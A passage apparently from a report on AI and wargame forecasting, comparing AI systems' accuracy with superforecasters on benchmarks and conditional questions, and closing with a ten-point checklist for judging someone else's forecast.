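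Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' work, disputes that comparison. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the human forecasts date from 2024 and came from people working largely alone. It also complains that models may copy the market prices they are shown. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) supports part of the complaint about copying. On ForecastBench's market questions, 442 entries scored worse than the market price they had received. No entry reliably beat that price, but neither did the superforecasters.

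Metaculus, which uses fresh human forecasts and hides them from the AI systems, has also found the gap between AI and human forecasters closing. In the second quarter of 2025, a team of the best AI systems gave the eventual outcome roughly 18 per cent less probability, on average, than a team of professional forecasters did. By summer 2026 the difference was about 0.3 per cent, which could easily be due to chance. Wilson (2026) also reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of all 274 systems did much worse than a team of the best ten.

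For an ordinary question that resolves within a few months, a good AI forecasting system is probably the best value. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) notes that hiring superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. No comparable evidence shows that adding a wargame improves the forecast.

The case for using a game is stronger for conditional questions, such as what a government will do if it loses a drone. According to Alexander, about a year ago AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, and experts think they still trail the best superforecasters. Lee and colleagues found something similar when they tested 24 models on a strategy game between five computer-controlled civilisations. When given a relevant new fact, the models usually moved their forecasts in the right direction but by the wrong amount. None did better than a base rate taken from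 other games. The models also overestimated rare events in the simulated cities, giving average forecasts of 5 to 30 per cent for events that happened 1.5 per cent of the time. However, they ran most of the models with as little reasoning as the settings allowed, so models might do better with more reasoning.

Adoption is also hard to forecast because it depends partly on how fast AI improves, which both human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated. Alexander writes that in summer 2026 top forecasters gave AI a 5 per cent chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics, by the end of the year, and that AI did solve one. A forecast of when a drone will be able to fly without a pilot could be too late for the same reason, and a game whose rulebook fixes the drone's abilities can't correct it.

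Organisers can test whether their game improves forecasts by giving a panel of forecasters the same background documents, letting a random half also read the game report, and comparing the two halves' Brier scores over many questions. If the game used only AI players, they should also ask the same model directly what the government will do. Both results draw on the same training, so the game may just take more work to produce the same answer.

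### A checklist for someone else's forecast

1. Does the question name an actor, an event, a deadline and a source that will settle it?
2. Is the stated probability just the share of runs? If so, ignore it.
3. What is the base rate, and which past cases did the forecaster count?
4. Is there a dated record from before the first run of which results would raise the forecast and which would lower it?
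5. How many different models, scenarios and groups of people took part? The number of runs matters much less.
6. Did the result survive changes to the wording, the menu and the umpire?
7. What did people and AI systems forecast for the same question without seeing the game?
8. Has the forecaster published all earlier forecasts, including the failures, and did they score better than base rates on the same questions?
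9. Who paid for the game, and what do they want to buy?
10. If the number will go into a military plan, is there a safety case that an outsider can check?
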